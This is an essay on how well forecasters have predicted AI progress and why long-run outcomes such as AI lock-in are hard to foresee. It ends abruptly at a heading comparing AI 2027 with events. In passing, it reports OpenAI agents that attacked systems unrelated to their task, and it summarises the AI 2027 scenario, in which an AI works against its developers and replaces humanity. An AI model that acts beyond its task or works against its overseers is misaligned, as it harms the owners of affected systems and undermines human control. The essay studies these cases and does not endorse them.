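Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than most participants expected on three standard tests, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Across all four results, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

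The four results are clearly related, because a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' view of AI would be almost untenable, since the product of their four probabilities is about 1 in 32,000. It is fairer to say that in 2022 the superforecasters made one large mistake about the pace of AI, and that the experts made a smaller version of it.

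The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate, so they were not more accurate overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the 0.32 million the superforecasters had expected and the 0.60 million the experts had. Neither always trusting specialists nor always assuming they oversell their own field would have worked for both AI and climate.

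Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the third percentile of the tournament. However, individual participants could not beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. When everyone's forecasts were *pooled* (combined into one number by a stated rule, in this case the median), the result was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change method, but it did not beat extending the trend.

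#### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. They sorted the participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run much as everyone else did, and months of debate had not brought the participants to agreement. For anyone deciding who should steer AI, this disagreement matters more than the Olympiad result. If nearly all of the most accurate forecasters had been alarmed, or nearly all relaxed, a government could have given their view extra weight without following their reasoning. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, but even if it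 carried over perfectly, a government would have to choose between skilled forecasters who expect very different things, and it could not use their scores to make that choice.

Thirty-eight questions provide little evidence for ranking forecasters, especially when all of them are fairly good, so the tournament could have missed a weak correlation. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

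### Forecasts of AI since 2025

In the summer of 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. The tournament recorded its participants' views in 2022. In LEAP, the institute asks the same people some questions again later, which can show whether they learn from their mistakes and how quickly.

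The panel's forecasts had risen somewhat by the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated the impact that AI will have had by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average started lower and rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

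The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, defined strictly as a commercial system that outperforms professionals in the top tenth of every profession at nearly all their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The AI Futures Project's date for AI replacing human AI researchers is much earlier, 2027, partly because the definitions differ. An AI that can do those researchers' work might still fall short of the best accountants and lawyers.

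One of the wave's shorter-range forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

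#### The Millennium Prize problems

The clearest failure was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar reward, and mathematicians had settled only one by 2025. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve one, or do much to help solve one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and in November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers.

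The three forecasts therefore score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. They all concern the same event, so they count as one miss, and a forecast of 10% still allows that the event may happen. Other people did worse. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and their median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054 (recounted in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

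The mathematics miss is more damaging than the earlier ones. Forecasters in 2022 could say that hardly anyone knew how quickly language models would improve, but LEAP's experts had seen AI improve faster than predicted for several years, and most of them still underestimated its progress.

#### Who came closest

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panellist, compared the accuracy of different groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, predicted only somewhat faster progress than occurred.

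Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He blames two errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often split the difference between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misread small scores. He says a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly every question may not be far from passing most of them.

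Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be running at $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have had little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. They had seen that a technology could improve very quickly while the economy hardly changed. This was a relatively easy prediction, because national output rarely jumps within a year or two, whatever new technology appears, and simply assuming no change would also have been right.

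Todd's scores are not enough reason to trust company heads over other forecasters. Company heads have a commercial reason to predict fast progress in any period, and Todd scored them over a period when progress was fast. This helped their scores, just as the calm after 1997 helped those of people who thought nuclear war unlikely. To tell insight from a habit of predicting fast progress, researchers would also need forecasts from periods when AI disappointed people. Todd also has a stake in the result, since he argued in 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he reports his misses in enough detail for readers to judge.

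### Short-range skill, human and artificial

Over shorter periods, crowds of forecasters do very well. In 2026 Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University published a study in the journal PNAS, first released as the preprint *The knowability of the future*. The team examined about a million resolved forecasts from the forecasting website Metaculus and from three prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The main result, as Tabarrok (2026) sums it up in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is that events the crowd gave a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time.

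The crowds were well calibrated on average but made some consistent errors. They overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections (Blizovsky 2026, *Research from Tel Aviv University*, in Hebrew). Experts made the opposite error about AI benchmarks, so no simple correction, such as always raising forecasts about technology, would work. Good calibration also doesn't show how much the crowds knew, since Ben was perfectly calibrated when he forecast 40% every morning. And the questions looked only hours to years ahead, on platforms whose forecasts together cover just a decade, so the study doesn't show how accurate the same crowds would be 25 years ahead.

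AI systems are now about as good as skilled people at short-range questions. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting bots compete with professional human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time.

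The teams could still differ in skill despite so small a gap. Metaculus calculated that the spring results were compatible with anything from a lead of nearly five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two for the bots. The bots' score also depends on which bots are on the team. Wilson compared the professionals with a team of the ten best bots, but a team of all 274 lost by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

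ForecastBench, a separate contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment supplies human superforecasters to paying clients, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. For some of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, a program can largely find the answer in a database, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about new political situations on which there is little data. Nobody has checked, either, how far the leading systems produce their own forecasts and how far they repackage prediction-market prices.

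That last objection matters most for the long run. A bot can draw on a market's forecast only if enough people are betting on the question, and few people will tie up their money until 2060. Bot makers would also lack quick feedback. Metaculus reports that all 297 questions in its spring tournament had answers by the end of May, so bot makers could see what had worked and adjust their programs within months. With 25-year forecasts, they would have to wait 25 years for the same feedback, which would allow one round of adjustment in a career.

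Some evidence suggests that an early advantage can last. In Tetlock's study, the proliferation specialists were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25. But they were answering the same question about the same countries throughout, in a field with fairly regular causes. A bot that predicts next month's election results well has shown a much narrower ability. Researchers also can't avoid waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve by giving today's models the questions from 1997, because those models were trained on text that mentions Pakistan's nuclear tests. They would need a model trained only on text from before that year.

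## Why ultimate outcomes are harder to foresee than capabilities

Most of the forecasts that researchers have been able to score are about definite events, such as a nuclear test or a benchmark result. Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what society will be like afterwards. A correct capability forecast may not help much with this broader, vaguer question.

Personalised news is an example. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, who ran the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined a newspaper that software would put together for each reader. He was right about the capability, and by the late 2010s programs were choosing what billions of people saw on Facebook and YouTube. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 2001 and the activist Eli Pariser in 2011 warned of echo chambers and "filter bubbles", in which readers would meet only views they already held. According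 to an essay on AI ethics from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, such predictions treated a possible trap as an inevitable one. In practice, many people who get news through social media come across more sources than people who don't, partly because friends post articles they would never have looked for.

The essay gives a newer example too. When language models became able to write fluent political text, some commentators expected synthetic content to destroy democratic institutions by itself. The models could indeed write the text, but the many national elections of 2024 passed without that collapse. (One year of elections can't rule out slower damage.)

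Social outcomes are harder to forecast than capabilities partly because they depend on more things. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a technology will work by 2040, but its social outcome also depends on its price, the law, rival products and people's habits. If each of those four has an 80% chance of going as expected, given that the others do, the predicted outcome has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8⁴, or about 37%.

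The further ahead forecasters look, the fewer of these conditions they can treat as fixed. The Knight essay uses "technological horizon" for the limit of the futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Beyond it, a forecaster has to imagine a whole society and then guess how AI would change it.

### Discoveries that nobody can describe yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history:

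1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second premise by arguing that anyone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. He applied this to calculating machines as well as people, since no predictor can know its own future results before it produces them. A more capable AI would therefore face the same limit, although it might predict further ahead than people can.

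People can often predict that a discovery will come, and roughly what it will do, without knowing what it is. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose work Fisher and Severini discuss, argues that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but the next one takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. Such trends can mislead. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But the trend in microchips held for decades, and forecasters who relied on it did well without knowing how engineers would make the next generation of chips.

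Outcomes are harder to predict than capabilities because they can depend on how a capability is achieved. A forecaster might correctly predict that batteries will store twice as much energy by 2040 without knowing their chemistry. Whether those batteries enrich Chile, which has lithium, or Congo, which has cobalt, depends on the chemistry. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, but he rejected unconditional prophecies.

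### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about society, unlike one about an eclipse, can change the outcome because people may act on it. Forecasts of electricity demand and claims that AI is inevitable can help bring about what they predict. A warning can instead help prevent the harm it describes. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems would discriminate against minorities if organisations used them carelessly, and they proposed remedies. The harm so far has been smaller than their work might have led readers to fear, and the Knight essay credits the warnings. That may be right, but the record would look much the same if the researchers had overestimated the danger.

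In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that forecasters can sometimes allow for the effect of publishing their forecast. Suppose an accident has a 60% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts precautions that cut the risk by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the precautions bring the risk down to 30%. If the published probability is *x*, the true one is 0.6 − 0.5*x*. The two are equal when *x* is 0.4, so a published forecast of 40% will be correct.

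This works only if the forecaster knows how people will react and if their reaction changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose instead that the risk is 60%, and a regulator will cut it to 10% only if the published forecast is 50% or more. Then no published forecast can be right, because the risk stays at 60% after any forecast below 50% and falls to 10% after any other.

Forecasts of capabilities and of outcomes both change behaviour. Chip makers used the expected rate of improvement as a production target, which helped to keep the trend going. People with different aims respond differently to an outcome forecast, so the same forecast may lead investors to speed up development, regulators to slow it down and voters to replace the regulators.

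### Small causes and changing standards

In some systems, tiny differences grow until they dominate the outcome, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found with simulated weather in the 1960s. If a forecaster's error doubles every year, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten years. Who happens to lead a country or a company may have effects that grow in this way.

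Averages can be predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Tetlock once blamed "butterfly dynamics" for the failure of ten-year political forecasts. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), suspects this was too pessimistic, because in Tetlock's data accuracy fell towards chance but stayed above it. Averages help less when a single decision could settle the outcome, as many people fear with AI.

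Even a complete description of the year 2200 would leave open whether things had turned out well. If an English clergyman from 1800 saw Britain today, he might conclude from the empty churches and easy divorce that the country had collapsed morally. Most people living there now would disagree. Technology can also change the standards people judge by, as reliable contraception changed attitudes to sex outside marriage. Some outcomes, such as famine and extinction, are bad by almost anyone's standards, but people who agree on every fact about a future in which machines do all the work may still disagree about whether it is a good one.

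### Cluelessness

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used this ignorance as an objection to *consequentialism*, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. The consequences anyone can see are a tiny part of the total. *The Cluelessness Objection*, from an online textbook of utilitarianism, imagines a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) take the argument to the absurd conclusion that, if consequentialism were true, it would be almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.

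In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts that nobody can tell which of two acts will actually have the better consequences. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay is enough to make it a different child, whose whole life then follows from your decision. You also can't assume that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be a gain or a loss of one unit, the average imbalance is about 80 units, and with a million effects it is about 800.

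#### Simple cases

These effects matter less when someone has to decide. Helping the old lady across the road might lead to a dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. The two possibilities cancel in *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, even though the actual effects won't. That leaves only the benefit of getting her across the road. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

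Lenman objected that such reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red is one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but a tenth if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replied that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Doctors rely on something like the principle of indifference whenever they interpret a medical trial from a neutral starting point, and the two stories about the old lady are exact mirror images, unlike red and not red.

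Other defenders of consequentialism don't need the principle. A later essay that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that saving a child is worth one life in expectation until somebody offers a reason to think otherwise, and that ignorance isn't such a reason. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can follow them without tracing the effects of each act. Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world, which persuades few people to stop believing that such a world exists.

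#### Complex cases

Greaves thinks unforeseeable effects are a real problem when there are substantial reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Her example is donating to provide bed nets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths averted but leave out the effects on population size, which may be larger and could be good or bad depending on whether the world has too many people or too few. Foreign-funded clinics might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments are not symmetrical, so assuming that they cancel out would be arbitrary.

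Anthropic's delay could make rivals more careful or let a less careful one catch up, and either effect could last.

One response is to choose a probability anyway and act on it. Greaves explores an alternative in which a person keeps a set of probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose delaying has an expected value of +3 relative to carrying on under one of these probabilities, and −2 under another. A liberal rule permits an option unless some alternative beats it on every probability in the set, so it permits both delaying and carrying on. A restrictive rule forbids an option if an alternative beats it on any probability in the set, so it forbids both. Neither rule helps the person choose between them, which may explain why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

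*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. In practice, the line seems to move as people learn more. A choice that looks like a coin toss may become complex once someone finds a reason to expect one result more than another.

### How quickly influence fades

Even if we know whether an effect is good, we also need to know how long it will last. Suppose it survives each year with probability 1 − *r*. Then, as with the yearly risk of nuclear war, it survives *T* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*, which is close to e^(−*rT*) when *r* is small. On average it lasts about 1/*r* years.

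| Yearly chance of the effect ending (*r*) | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A law with a 1% yearly chance of repeal and one with a 0.01% chance are both very stable for most purposes, but the second is about 21,000 times as likely to survive a thousand years. Forecasters have no record that would let them tell such small risks apart.

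Tarsney uses this kind of fading to test *longtermism*, the view that people should choose actions mainly for their effects on the far future. He compares two ways of giving away $1 million. Giving it to health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing human extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This second estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Tarsney assumed that all human labour for a thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point, then calculated how much of that labour $1 million would buy.

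In his model, the benefit lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe would do so, and so would a replacement civilisation, because from then on there would have been a civilisation either way. If humanity stays on Earth and each year of its existence is worth 6 billion years of healthy life, the expected benefit is roughly

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ *r* = 0.00012 ÷ *r*.

This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or one cancelling event in about 83 million years. If people settle other stars, *r* only has to be below 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so over much of the range a tenfold fall in *r* makes the benefit about ten thousand times larger.

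These thresholds depend heavily on the other guesses. If $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much value as today, the threshold without star travel would rise from 0.000000012 to 0.006. Because changing two guesses moves the answer by a factor of 500,000, the model is better for identifying which assumptions matter than for deciding where to send money.

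Uncertainty about *r* strengthens the longtermist's case. If *r* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, an effect has a 45% chance of surviving a millennium, almost entirely because *r* might be 0.01%. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.6%. Tarsney finds that a one-in-a-million chance of both star settlement and a very low *r* is enough to make preventing extinction about 47 times better than the health programmes. This makes him uneasy, because the case may then rest on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, and philosophers disagree about whether to act on such probabilities.

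Tarsney also expects reforms of values and institutions to fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, since later generations can undo the reforms or arrive at them anyway. This weakens the case for trying to steer AI's long-run direction by writing good rules now. His model also sets harmful side effects aside and assumes that people can give precise probabilities, so it doesn't address complex cluelessness, which matters because a lasting effect is valuable only if it is good.

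### Lock-in, where influence stops fading

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could bring *r* close to zero for some institutions and values. They say lock-in happens when an event greatly reduces notable uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument and adds to it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought.

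The central mechanism is an AI that enforces a constitution. A dominant government would train the AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and would give it control of the police and the army. The government would store copies of the AI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. If later versions began to drift, the government could reload the original to check them. MacAskill likens this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

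His other mechanisms remove things that have broken up past regimes. Rulers could avoid death, perhaps as digital copies of themselves. They could design AI citizens, and eventually children, to share their values, so that nobody would want to rebel. People could alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable. Once people had invented nearly every possible technology, no new one would upset the balance of power. There might also be no rivals left to upset it, or defence might become so much easier than attack that whoever first claimed a star system could keep it forever.

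A government can achieve lock-in without starting out permanently secure. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is secure for ten years uses them to become secure for twenty, and then for forty. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in its first term. If that risk stays the same in every term, like the constant *r* that Tarsney assumes, the government will eventually fall. If the risk halves each term, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the chance that it never falls is about 81%.

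#### Objections to lock-in

No empire or creed has stayed unchanged for long, which is the obvious objection to the idea that society could settle into a stable state. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. The analogy shows that long turmoil can end in stability, but not that society will end that way. His case for that relies on mechanisms for keeping society stable, which depend on technology that doesn't exist. An AI that keeps to a constitution for a million years would have to be far more reliable than the OpenAI agents that attacked systems unrelated to their task this year.

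Distance might also defeat lock-in. A commenter on MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, points out that no signal travels faster than light, so settlements around different stars could not stay in close contact and would drift apart. Each settlement could carry its own copy of the enforcing AI. If the copies checked one another, this would slow the drift, though nobody knows for how long. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

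MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, but his argument would hold with a much lower figure, because even a modest chance of lock-in would matter if its effects lasted as long as civilisation.

He also doubts that extinction is as special as longtermists tend to think. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Failing that, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly decide who lives here, and its value would depend on whether humans would do better than their replacements. Sceptics say nobody can make that kind of judgement about a distant civilisation.

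### When a predictable future is a permanent one

A low *r* preserves mistakes as well as achievements. If *r* is 1% a year, a constitution has almost no chance of lasting a millennium, whether it is good or bad. If *r* is 0.01%, it will probably last. The lower rate would make the world much easier to forecast a thousand years ahead, but it would also make the world much harder for its inhabitants to correct.

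Lock-in also makes the future predictable only once people can no longer change it. Before then, they may not know who will win or which values will prevail. This is a more severe version of the Collingridge dilemma, which still allows slow and expensive correction. Because moral standards change, even founders with good intentions could do great harm by making their values permanent. If the governments of 1750 had been able to do this, most would have preserved slavery.

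In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes keeping options open by delaying irreversible steps, including large claims to resources in space, and by giving major laws an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, whose temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later.

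Expiry dates are also risky, because a law against seizing power with AI would come up for renewal too, perhaps when someone was strong enough to block its renewal. People who fear that a fascist movement will one day win have a reason to entrench democracy while they can, but fascists would have the same reason to entrench fascism if they won. Keeping the future open may therefore require a few rules that are very hard to repeal, and the people who write them won't know how they will turn out.

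## Foresight methods that do not depend on prediction

Lawmakers can test a hard-to-repeal law against several possible futures before they pass it. Planners have developed methods for this since the 1950s. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review of more than 100 books and articles for the American foreign-policy think tank fp21, describes the main ones.

### How the main methods work

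The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, invented the *Delphi survey* to forecast how technology would affect warfare. A coordinator puts the same questions to a group of experts, who answer separately. The coordinator shows everyone a summary of the answers, often with people's reasons but without their names, and the experts can revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior member to disagree with a famous one. According to fp21, Delphi makes forecasts more accurate, but so do other ways of combining people's views, most of which take less time.

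The original Delphi method is a way of predicting. In 1970, Murray Turoff proposed the *policy Delphi* for questions with no single correct answer. In this version, experts also judge what ought to happen, and the coordinator tries to bring out their disagreements instead of settling them.

*Scenario planning* starts from what planners can't predict. Suppose a space agency is revising its rules on orbital debris. It chooses a period, say the next 20 years, and looks for early signs of change in politics, business, technology and law. It then picks two important uncertainties, such as how many satellites there will be and whether one company will own most of them. Taking two outcomes for each gives four futures, and staff imagine running the agency in each. In a crowded orbit, a company that owns most of the satellites has the most to lose from a collision and may clean up without being told,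 but if hundreds of companies share the orbit, each gains by leaving the work to the others. A rule that relies on voluntary cleanup might therefore work with one dominant owner and fail with many. The exercise shows the agency where its rule is weak and what to watch for, but not which future is likely. It also leaves out any surprise that nobody thought to include.

*Backcasting* starts with a future that people want and works backward to the steps that would lead there. If a space agency wants debris to stop accumulating by 2045, spacecraft that remove dead satellites might have to be in routine service by 2040. A launch fee to pay for them might have to start by 2035. Before that, governments would need to agree on when one country may touch another's satellite. The most urgent step is therefore a legal one, which engineers starting from today's technology could easily miss. Backcasting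 doesn't show that anyone will take these steps.

#### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed *robust decision making* at RAND for cases where people can't agree on how likely the possible futures are. The aim is a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, compared with the alternatives. The analysts work roughly as follows:

1. They list the policies, the things they are unsure about and what would count as success, and build a computer model that connects them.
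2. They run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain inputs.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails.
4. They change the policy to deal with those failures, often by adding a step that takes effect only if circumstances change, and run it again.

An early study asked whether a government that wanted both lower greenhouse gas emissions and economic growth should tax carbon, subsidise low-carbon technology or do both. The researchers varied thirty inputs, including the damage from climate change and the cost of solar power, to create 1,611 futures. Having the tax was better in every future. A subsidy was worth adding except in futures where climate damage was small and new technology spread easily.

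The 1,611 futures are combinations that the researchers chose, and they aren't necessarily equally likely. If a policy failed in 161 of them, that wouldn't mean it had a 10% chance of failing. To decide about the subsidy, the researchers still had to estimate some probabilities, but only for two inputs instead of thirty. The method therefore reduces the need for prediction but doesn't remove it. It also can't reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the model, such as a war. When no policy does well everywhere, decision-makers still need a rule for choosing, such as the lowest expected loss or the smallest regret.

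### A Delphi on European AI policy

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi to ask how the European Union should govern AI. Of the 203 experts they invited, 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round in April and May 2024, 19 answered the second in May and June, and 12 answered both. Most were academics, think-tank or NGO staff, or EU policymakers. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and only one answered the second.

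In the first round, the experts rated how desirable and how likely eight statements were, from 1 (very undesirable or unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or likely). The table gives the average ratings for six of them.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global governance of AI exists by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
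| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe limits on larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU rules drive companies and skilled workers abroad | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the experts thought the policies they most wanted were the least probable. The averages support a weaker claim. Global governance and citizen panels were the two most desirable statements, and both scored much lower for probability than for desirability. But a probability score of 2.82 is only just below the neutral score of 3, and the experts thought severe limits on models and an exodus of companies were even less likely.

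When the experts ranked five priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last. The result was close. Participation had an average rank of 3.14, against 2.81 for the top priority, making AI transparent, fair and trustworthy. Several experts found the ranking questions hard to answer. One thought participation was important, but that defining the mechanisms it would feed into was even more important.

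In the second round, which produced a clearer result, the experts rated what would keep EU law useful as AI changes. They gave 4.44 out of 5 to having enough money and staff for enforcement. They gave 3.61 to defining AI in a way that favours no particular technology, an approach the EU has emphasised, and 3.39 to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision before they have to comply fully with the law. They also rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, though a panel with more people from industry might not have.

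This study departed from the usual Delphi procedure. The researchers gave the second-round panel only general findings from the first round, and they asked new questions, partly because seven of the 19 panelists were new. Panelists therefore could not revise their answers after seeing what the others thought. The averages show what a small group believed in 2024, but not which opinions the panelists would have kept after debating them.

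### AI 2027, a scenario that was also a forecast

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over concerns that it was acting recklessly. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that followed events all the way through.

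AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and started again. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers, by August one that can do all AI research, and by December one far better than people at every mental task. When staff find signs that their AI is working against them, the company and the government must choose between slowing down and racing a Chinese rival two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, AI replaces humanity. The slowdown ending was written afterwards by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. This is close to backcasting, though AI 2027 does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

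Most scenario planners avoid saying which future will happen, but *AI 2027* states that "our goal is predictive accuracy". It presents its scenario as a best guess at one of many possible futures, and Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Lawfare that it would be wrong in a bunch of ways. *AI 2027* also says that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 are much better grounded than its later ones, because the earlier forecasts could mostly extend existing trends.

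#### How the scenario compares with events

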